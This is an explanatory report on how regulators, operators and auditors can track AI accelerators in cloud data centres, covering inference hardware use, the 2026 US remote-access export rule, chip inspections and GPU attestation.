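# Monitoring and auditing AI inference hardware in cloud data centres

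## What an audit of inference hardware has to establish

An audit of AI inference hardware checks which specialised chips a data centre holds, who uses them, and what they compute. A cloud company may audit the customers who rent its machines, or a regulator or outside auditor may audit the cloud company. The evidence can include invoices, billing logs, power meter readings, statements that the chips sign cryptographically, and repeat runs of a sample of the work.

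A few companies own most of these chips, which are called accelerators. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All but Meta rent part of it out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from other companies. The company that owns or runs the hardware is the operator, and a customer who rents it is a tenant.

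### Training, inference and the two phases of a reply

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. During training, a computer works through a large body of data and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the model's outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce an output from an input someone supplies. The weights stay fixed during inference. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) contrasts training, which takes weeks, with inference, where users expect a response in seconds or less.

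In practice, inference can be part of training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how a developer can use a model to generate large numbers of proofs, programs or essays, keep the best, and train the next model on them. The chips that generate this material are running inference by any technical test, but the work is part of a training programme. An auditor who records those chips as running inference is correct but may still have missed what the regulator wanted to know.

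Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the reply. In the second, decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, since each depends on those before it. Prefill stores intermediate results in the key–value (KV) cache, and decode reads them at every step instead of processing the prompt again.

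Arithmetic speed limits prefill, and memory speed limits decode. This can be seen roughly for a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, running on a chip that reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory (the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator) and performs, say, 10^15 operations a second. Reading all the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 1.4 × 10^11 in all, which takes 0.14 milliseconds.

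With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all 1,000, so it does 140 milliseconds of arithmetic for 21 milliseconds of reading. In decode with a single user, it has to read every weight again for each token. That takes 21 milliseconds for only 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by batching, which means producing a token for many users on each pass through the weights. In this example, arithmetic would take as long as reading with about 150 simultaneous users, ignoring the time needed to read the KV cache.

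Simulations support this. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, varied the memory speed of a simulated H100 from 1 to 4 trillion bytes a second and found that prefill time did not change in proportion. Because the two phases strain different parts of the chip, operators often run them on different servers. They then have to send the KV cache between those servers over the network, which adds communication overhead that *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) describes as non-negligible. One inference service can therefore produce two quite different patterns of hardware use. The prefill pattern is awkward for an auditor because, as Ma and Patterson point out, prefill resembles training in that both process many tokens in parallel.

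### The chips, and how operators sell them

Graphics processing units (GPUs) began as chips for drawing images. They contain many small cores that do simple calculations in parallel, which suits the matrix multiplications that make up most of an AI model's computation. Nvidia is the best-known maker.

Custom AI chips are the work of companies that wanted hardware for this arithmetic alone, often for their own data centres. Google has its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon has Trainium and Inferentia. They are a large part of the total: Epoch AI estimates that Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, and that TPUs account for almost 4 million of them. (The conversion uses rated arithmetic speed, so, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it fits training better than work that depends on memory.)

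A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user sets after manufacture, by connecting a fixed stock of simple logic gates into the design a job needs. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, offers machines with up to eight FPGAs for work such as genomics, satellite communication and live video, according to its announcement *Now Available*. The fast memory on each FPGA runs at about a seventh of the speed of the H100's, so these chips are a poor choice for the largest language models but can run smaller ones.

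A chip's type is weak evidence of its use. In April 2026 Google announced one TPU for training, the 8t, and another for inference, the 8i. It has since added two more, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes one of them as a system for secure and confidential inference. But Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, wrote in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both the 8t and the 8i "can run various workloads". An inventory that lists 10,000 TPU 8i chips therefore makes inference likely but does not prove it.

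The form of the sale matters more, because it determines how much the operator can observe. At one end of the range, the tenant rents a bare machine, which is a whole server, and chooses all the software on it; Oracle's *Cloud Compute FAQ* states that Oracle installs none of its own. The operator still controls the network, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud*, but has difficulty collecting readings from inside the accelerators.

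With a virtual machine, the operator keeps a layer of software on the server called the hypervisor, which can divide the hardware into isolated machines, each with its own operating system. The tenant controls everything above the hypervisor, and the operator controls everything below it.

The third product is a model behind an API, an interface through which one program calls another. The operator runs the model, and the customer sends and receives text without access to the machine. The company that made the model may be a third party that cannot see the traffic. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, AWS copies the model maker's software into accounts that only AWS can enter, so the maker has no access to logs, prompts or replies. Heim and colleagues left such services out of their definition of a compute provider. That was sensible for a scheme focused on large training runs, but an audit of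 inference cannot exclude them, because the API is one of the main ways companies sell inference.

### One chat request, from the user to the chip and back

Suppose a travel company runs a chat assistant on a model it reaches through a cloud API, and a customer asks the assistant for a hotel in Lisbon.

| Step | What happens | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question travels, encrypted, from the customer's phone to the travel company | The customer and the travel company can read it; network carriers can log its size, timing and destination |
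| 2 | The travel company adds its own instructions and sends the full prompt to the API | The travel company has the text; the operator can log the account, the time and the length |
| 3 | The operator's serving software turns the prompt into tokens and queues it with other requests | The operator's software handles the text, and automated checks may scan it |
| 4 | One set of accelerators carries out prefill | The operator can record power, memory use and chip activity |
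| 5 | The KV cache crosses the network to a second set, if the operator separates the phases | The operator can record the size and timing of the transfer |
| 6 | The second set carries out decode, token by token | The operator can record the same readings as in step 4 |
| 7 | The reply goes back through the API and the travel company to the customer | The operator's software, the travel company and the customer all handle the text |

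The operator limits its own access to the text at steps 3 and 7. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for automated checks and allows storage or review of inputs and outputs only in certain circumstances, under a security model called "zero operator access". The travel company can also switch on its own log, and AWS advises customers to enable one that collects the model's input and output data. The tenant may well therefore hold a full record of the conversation.

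If the travel company had rented bare machines and run the model itself, steps 3 to 6 would have taken place inside its own software. The operator would still have had the billing records, power readings and network traffic, but it could not have seen the text. Heim and colleagues report that operators typically cannot inspect a tenant's code or data, and the industry designed its systems that way.

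The right-hand column does not list an outside auditor under either arrangement, so an auditor must get its information from the parties listed there or from an instrument it has put in place.

### Three questions that need separate answers

An audit has to establish which accelerators are present and where they are, who uses them, and what they compute. Good evidence for one of these is not enough to establish the others.

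An audit of inference hardware has to establish separately which chips are in a building, who is using them, and what they are running. Suppose an inspector visits a data centre and finds 1,000 accelerators whose serial numbers all match the operator's list. This establishes only what the building held that day. Rental records show that a reseller has taken 600 of the chips, and the reseller, when asked, names a bank as its client. If the reseller is truthful, the inspector now knows the user, but not whether the bank is answering customers' questions or training a trading model overnight. Similarly, proof that 600 chips ran inference on a particular model would not identify the client or the building.

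Even an accurate count of chips by owner and country would not show who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but this leaves out the computing power they rent from data centres abroad. The number of chips and the hours they ran set an upper limit on how much computation took place, but do not show what kind it was. Heim and colleagues give the example of a customer who could use the same accelerators for one large training run, several small ones, or serving a model.

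### Who checks whom

In one kind of audit, the operator checks its tenants. Heim and colleagues argue for this by analogy with banks, which verify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Operators already know whom they bill and for how many hours of which hardware, and they can cut a tenant off. The audit is harder when a tenant disguises its work or splits it among several operators.

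When an outside party, the verifier, audits an operator, it usually checks a declaration, which is the operator's or tenant's statement of what a set of chips is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines the most demanding version, in which states verify one another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. It separates checking declared uses from searching for undeclared ones, and divides the search into accounting for all the work in known data centres and making sure that nobody has a hidden one. Ruling out hidden data centres may be the hardest part for a verifier facing a determined state, but an operator checking its tenants can skip it because it knows where its own buildings are.

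The two cases also differ in what counts as evidence. A power reading from the operator's own management software is good evidence about a tenant who cannot alter it, but a verifier who doubts the operator has to check the reading itself. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but none was adequate against a highly capable, state-level party running the model.

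Many data centres fall between the cases because the operator and the AI developer are the same firm. Google, for example, designs TPUs, runs the buildings that hold them and develops the Gemini models. Heim and colleagues concede that such a firm has little reason to police itself and suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by the regulator. An outside verifier is effectively the only independent check on in-house computing.

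### Why inference matters in its own right

Most rules on AI computing apply to training. They assume that the amount of computation used to train a model is a fair guide to how capable, and so how dangerous, it will be. Ansari compared the EU, US and UK training-threshold schemes in September 2026 and found that none of them covers inference.

Capability now also comes from computation at run time. A model can reason at greater length before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more inference computation improves performance about as much as five times (10^0.7) more training computation. On this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10^27. A model trained below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations could therefore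 perform like one far above it without any retraining.

Measurements support the general point, though not the exact exchange rate. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on hacking tasks that agents attempted with different token budgets. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. (The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with 80% reliability.) The gains were largest where an agent could check its own work, as in code and mathematics. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a rule based only on training is likely to miss more capability over time.

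Heim and colleagues note that the amount of computation a deployment uses is correlated with how many copies of the model are running and how fast they work. Both affect how much harm a dangerous model could do.

Inference is harder to monitor than training. Training benefits from having its chips in one place, whereas an operator can spread inference over many sites, so Ord expects governments to learn less from tracking the largest data centres than they used to. He sees a deeper problem with training thresholds, which sort models into those that need oversight and those that do not only once, when the training run ends. How much inference a model gets depends on how people choose to use it on a given day, so a regulator who wanted to limit it would need evidence from the hardware while it is running.

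## Find out what the law requires to be tracked

An audit usually starts from a legal duty, because the duty determines which records exist and who must hand them over. The most important duty for inference hardware came only weeks ago, in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted renting advanced chips to companies from China and some other countries. It applies whether the chips train models or run them. Other rules on AI computing mostly concern training, so they give an auditor of inference little to check.

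### The remote-access rule

The United States already required a licence to export advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a third country. The rules on renting were unclear, but Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent time on chips they could not buy (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026), and operators built data centres in Southeast Asia to serve them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimated that capacity rented abroad made up two-fifths of China's AI computing power, while ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, using a newer model, put it at roughly a fifth.

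BIS responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. It released BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule came into force three days later. (The text says "super intelligence", or SI, where most writers say AI, because an executive order substituted the term. It does not mean AI that surpasses people.)

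Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre gives covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. TPP, or total processing performance, is the export-control measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. BIS will decide applications case by case. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and has not stated what factors it will weigh.

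### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, not counting the extra speed it can gain by skipping zeros. Its TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed and halves the bit length, so the result is the same. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, which means that 757 H100s are under the limit and 758 are over it. National Law Review did the same sum for other hardware:

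| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is low compared with that of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The government never enforced that Biden-era rule, and BIS has now formally rescinded it.

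TPP measures speed, so the limit applies to how much capacity a customer has at one time, not how much work it does. On the rule's wording, a covered company could rent 700 H100s for a year, about 6.1 million chip-hours, and stay below the limit, while renting 1,000 H100s for a single day, or 24,000 chip-hours, would exceed it. A monthly bill that gives only total chip-hours does not show how many chips the customer had at one time.

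The count does not distinguish between training and inference. BIS's fuller explanation refers to computing power for "training or running" advanced models, although its summary emphasises training. An operator therefore cannot avoid the licence requirement by proving that its chips only ran inference.

In practice the limit constrains training more than inference. Running at, say, 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for the most capable models. For inference, the earlier figures for a 70-billion-weight model imply that one chip could produce at most about 7,000 tokens a second. Even at a tenth of that rate, the same 758 chips could generate ten tokens a second for each of more than 50,000 people at once.

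TPP is also a poor measure of inference capacity because it ignores memory speed, which limits the decode phase. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast (4.8 trillion bytes a second against 3.35 trillion). A tenant could therefore generate replies considerably faster by switching from the H100 to the H200.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each covered company separately or to all of them together at a data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts the access that covered companies receive at a data centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a single company's access, and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese tenants each rent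 100 H100s from one data centre. If their capacity is combined, it comes to 15.8 million TPP and the supplier needs a licence, but each tenant's own capacity is far below the limit. Operators would be wise to keep both totals until BIS settles the point.

The limit also applies across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the link between them is only digital. An operator that sends each inference request to whichever site has spare capacity is balancing workloads in this sense. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves covered customers from the rest. The definition does not clearly cover a customer that splits its work among unconnected operators.

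### Who has to know what

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. The new rule also requires a supplier to obtain information about the foreign data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who its customers are. These checks must cover whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

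According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also applies when a customer that is not itself covered trains models for a covered company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. A Singaporean firm that rents 1,000 H100s and supplies a model to a Chinese retailer could therefore bring the data centre within the rule. BIS's phrase "providing SI models" does not distinguish between handing over a model's weights and selling its replies through an API. If it covers both, an operator would need to know who its tenants' customers are, and usually only the tenants have that information.

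A tenant tells the data centre who its owner is, the data centre tells the supplier, and the supplier tells BIS if asked. Each party has to trust what the previous one reported, and no step involves examining the chips. These checks take little effort compared with an inspection, but a tenant can evade them by hiding its owner behind an intermediary.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts to provide covered companies with capacity above the limit, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for American companies' data centres abroad. An operator therefore has to keep its totals of this capacity up to date, because a supplier's check on the day of delivery does not cover later changes.

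A second test applies alongside the 12 million TPP limit. BIS now says that a 2023 control already covered data centres where a company from a covered country is the main remote user, with more than 50% of total computing power. A Chinese tenant with 250 of the 400 H100s in a small facility would meet only this second test, because it has 62.5% of the total but less than 4 million TPP. A tenant with 1,000 of 10,000 H100s would exceed only the 12 million limit, with nearly 16 million TPP but 10% of the total. To apply both tests, an auditor needs to count the chips in the whole data centre as well as the customer's share.

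Data centres that already provided covered companies with capacity above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future exports to them. WilmerHale finds this provision unclear because BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

The rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because chips installed in the United States have not left the country. In an interview with ChinaTalk, the former White House official Chris McGuire called the rule good but imperfect, since closing some loopholes makes others more important. The newsletter raised the possibility that rented computing will move from Malaysia to the Washington suburbs.

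### Five countries with a licence requirement of their own

Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS believes buyers there are more likely to divert them. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month's transactions to BIS.

These reports are the closest thing in the rule to a chip register. An overview in the National Law Review (2026) lists their contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the export classification, the product name and stock number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. An inspector could compare the quantities with the number of chips in a building but, because the list has no serial numbers, could not use the reports to tell whether 500 chips in a hall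 are the same 500 that the supplier delivered.

### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the chips serve only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses products for an online shopper or videos for a social media feed. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. This provision depends more than any other in the rule on what the chips compute.

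The definition is narrow. In the wording WilmerHale quotes, a tool must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or recommending what a business offers its users. A system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. If a retailer uses a language model to read product descriptions and rank them, the model may well fail the test of exclusive design because its maker designed it to generate text, even though the retailer uses it only to produce a ranking.

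An operator can partly check a system's design by asking for documents, but exclusive use is much harder to establish because it requires showing that nothing else ran on the chips. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to rank products, and at night, when there are fewer shoppers, uses 300 of them to run a chatbot. The retailer has lost the exemption, but the customer, chip count and invoice stay the same. Both jobs are inference, so proof that the chips did no training would not establish exclusive use. An operator that rents out bare machines cannot see the software, and would have to rely on the tenant's word or on what it can infer about the workload from chip readings.

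The supplier must send BIS a report that includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out, according to Katten. But the supplier is further from the computation than the operator, which may itself be unable to see it. An honest report therefore proves only that someone asked about the computation and received an answer. An operator could offer stronger evidence by running the recommender itself and giving the customer only the results, since the customer would then have no way to load other software, though BIS or an auditor would still have to trust the operator.

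The exemption may also be temporary for existing services. According to the rule's introductory explanation, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, which Katten points out contradicts the exemption. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Does BIS have the authority?

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider does not ship any goods, software or technology to the user. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed the legislation.

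The rule is meant to avoid the problem by regulating the chips. BIS can already attach conditions to what happens to American technology abroad, and it treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer" within the country, even if the hardware doesn't move. The 2023 control covers chips exported "for an entity" in a covered country, and BIS argues that this always included chips exported so that such an entity could rent them. It has encouraged anyone who violated that control under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

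BIS's legal case seems strongest when a supplier is about to ship chips to a data centre whose customers the supplier knows, because there is an export to license. Its case is weaker for chips that a foreign operator bought lawfully years ago and now rents to someone new. An auditor would most need the rule for these chips, since a change of tenant leaves no customs record.

The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle the matter by letting BIS control remote access by foreign persons, just as it can control transfers within a country (congress.wiki, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Because the Act concerns the user's access rather than the chip's export, it could plausibly apply to data centres inside the United States too. An earlier version passed the House but stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and the new one faces opposition from industry groups and foreign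 governments.

The House passed the current bill on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law when BIS issued its rule. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that the Senate's text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

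After the House vote, Wise (2026) told companies in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* to expect more customer verification and more documentation of individual transactions. BIS has now imposed much of this by rule, without the Act. If a court struck down that rule, operators could lose the legal reason to keep those records.

The Chip Security Act, also pending, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. Nvidia has developed its own tool for tracking this. The bill would help an auditor find a chip, but it would not identify who is renting it.

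### Thresholds that count training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, though it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The threshold applies to the total operations used to train one model, whereas the US limit of 12 million TPP applies to the combined speed of a group of chips. A developer could therefore exceed the EU threshold on a small cluster by training for long enough.

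The developer has to estimate its training computation, but the company that owns the data centre need not report who rented its chips. An operator's record of chip-hours can rule out that the developer crossed the threshold on those chips, but can't confirm it. If the chips could not have performed 10^25 operations in the recorded time, the developer cannot have crossed the threshold on them.

The United States briefly had a similar duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its existence and location. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 100,000 chips, more than 130 times the number that now triggers the remote-access rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

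Neither threshold counts inference, so even a complete and honest training record would not show an auditor how heavily people use the finished model.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

The US government first proposed KYC checks for cloud companies as a defence against hackers. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying foreign customers. The department's January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. It also added a duty to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not issued a final version when the Biden administration left office a year later.

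The 2024 proposal and the remote-access rule leave different gaps. The proposal would have covered American providers' machines inside the United States, which the remote-access rule does not cover. But it required AI reports only for training, so a foreign customer that ran only inference would have had only its identity checked. The remote-access rule covers inference, but customer information comes indirectly, through the companies that supply chips to foreign data centres.

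BIS has also used export licences to impose customer checks. In January 2026 it set conditions for licences to ship certain chips to China. One requires the recipient itself to use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to its machines (Federal Register, 2026).

### The White House Accord and its auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, introduces outside auditors but is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

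As reported, these commitments concern how each company manages safety and do not require an auditor to count accelerators, identify tenants or determine what a cluster is running. The standards due in January could add such a requirement, since a company's internal controls might include its records of who uses which chips. Even then, coverage would be incomplete, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies that together hold most of the world's AI computing power, are not among the six.

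## Count the chips and check where they are

To apply the 12 million TPP limit, an auditor needs to know how many chips a data centre holds. The auditor can start with the operator's own list, but it may include chips that have since left the building. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

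Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but many pass through server makers, distributors and a large number of small resellers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible under US law for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips. An auditor therefore can't assume the company that bought the chips still has them.

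### Inspecting the building

The most direct check is to visit the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the operator first send the inspectors its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will accompany them. On site, the inspectors would read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the numbers reported to BIS.

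Checking a fairly small sample can reveal a large fraud. Suppose an operator lists 10,000 GPUs, of which 1,000 are missing or fake. If inspectors pick 30 at random, the chance that all are genuine is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so they have a 96% chance of finding at least one problem. If only 100 are missing or fake, the inspectors need to check about 300 for a similar chance. The calculation holds only if the inspectors choose the sample, because the operator's staff could avoid racks with missing or fake GPUs.

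Counting chips also assumes that inspectors can recognise a fake, which is difficult if they rely on labels. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald summarise, the real servers had already gone to China, and the conspirators replaced them with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify who is showing them round, check the labels for tampering, and test that the equipment works.

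Visits take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. They consider two cheaper checks:

- **Live video.** An employee carries a camera through the data centre while the auditor gives directions, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code. The unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute recorded or AI-generated video, but Avellar and Grunewald still rate this as less effective than a visit.
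- **Return requests.** BIS names particular chips and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request went out. Operators already replace failed GPUs (about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056), so removing a few more should not be a great burden. BIS would first need a central register of chips and their owners.

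### How a GPU proves its identity

A modern Nvidia GPU can identify itself by signing messages with a private key, a secret number held on the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which is much harder to fake than a sticker. Nvidia publishes only an overview of this process, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026) reconstructed it on an H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its software.

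1. **The fused key.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into the silicon. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. **The certificate chain.** Nvidia issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that this key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. Further certificates vouch for the authority that signed it, ending with Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the one on the server, and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
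3. **The derived signing key.** When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. The result is an attestation key, which the device identity key certifies. This brings the number of certificates in the chain to five.
4. **The signed report.** The GPU sends the verifier a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each containing a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. (A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data change.)
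5. **The comparison.** The report also identifies the versions of the driver and start-up firmware. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. If any value does not match, the GPU fails.

The verifier also needs to know that the report is new. Intel's attestation service generates a random number for each check. The GPU must include that number in its signed report, so nobody can pass the check by replaying an old one.

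Challenging GPUs to prove their identities gives an auditor a better count than reading labels. If 1,000 different device identities answer fresh challenges, at least 1,000 genuine GPUs are switched on somewhere. There may be more, because the check misses any GPU that is switched off or disconnected. The check also doesn't cover the programs a tenant runs on the GPU, which need separate attestation.

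The auditor has to trust Nvidia at almost every step, because Nvidia installs the key, signs the certificates and supplies the reference values. Another company's verifier may not help much. For example, when Intel's service checks a GPU on its own, it sends the evidence to Nvidia's service and copies the result into its own signed statement.

The auditor also has to trust that nobody has extracted the key from the chip. The security model that Gu and colleagues describe does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections. These attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip, so they are a minor concern in most commercial audits. But a state that owns thousands of chips could accept losing some, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security hardware on AI chips, calls for stronger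 physical protection of the key.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service, automates this check, which would be slow to run by hand on thousands of GPUs. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent records the GPUs' power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors, and information about the server's processor, disks, network and drivers. It uses less than 1% of the server's processor time and cannot change any settings.

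The agent sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, it also collects signed evidence from each GPU and sends it to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia's May 2026 post introducing the service describes signatures only for this identity and firmware evidence. The other readings come from software on a server that the operator controls, so they are less trustworthy.

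The service monitors three generations of GPU, but attestation works only on the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, operators get the readings without the signed proof. The H100 itself supports attestation, since Gu and colleagues obtained a full attestation report from one. An auditor with a hall of H100s would need to use Nvidia's separate attestation tools or go back to inspecting serial numbers.

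The service is weaker at tracking location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* tells operators to group machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. A new machine appears as unassigned until the operator's staff assign it to a zone. If they put a server in the "Kuala Lumpur" zone, the dashboard will show it there wherever it actually is. The operator can also download the inventory as a spreadsheet, which is easy to edit, so an auditor should ask to see the records directly in Nvidia's service.

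Fleet Intelligence was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a statement in which Nvidia described it as a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of customers' products for US export compliance. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the information is for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Huang told the Senate that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, after failed attempts to inspect some shipments, but had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

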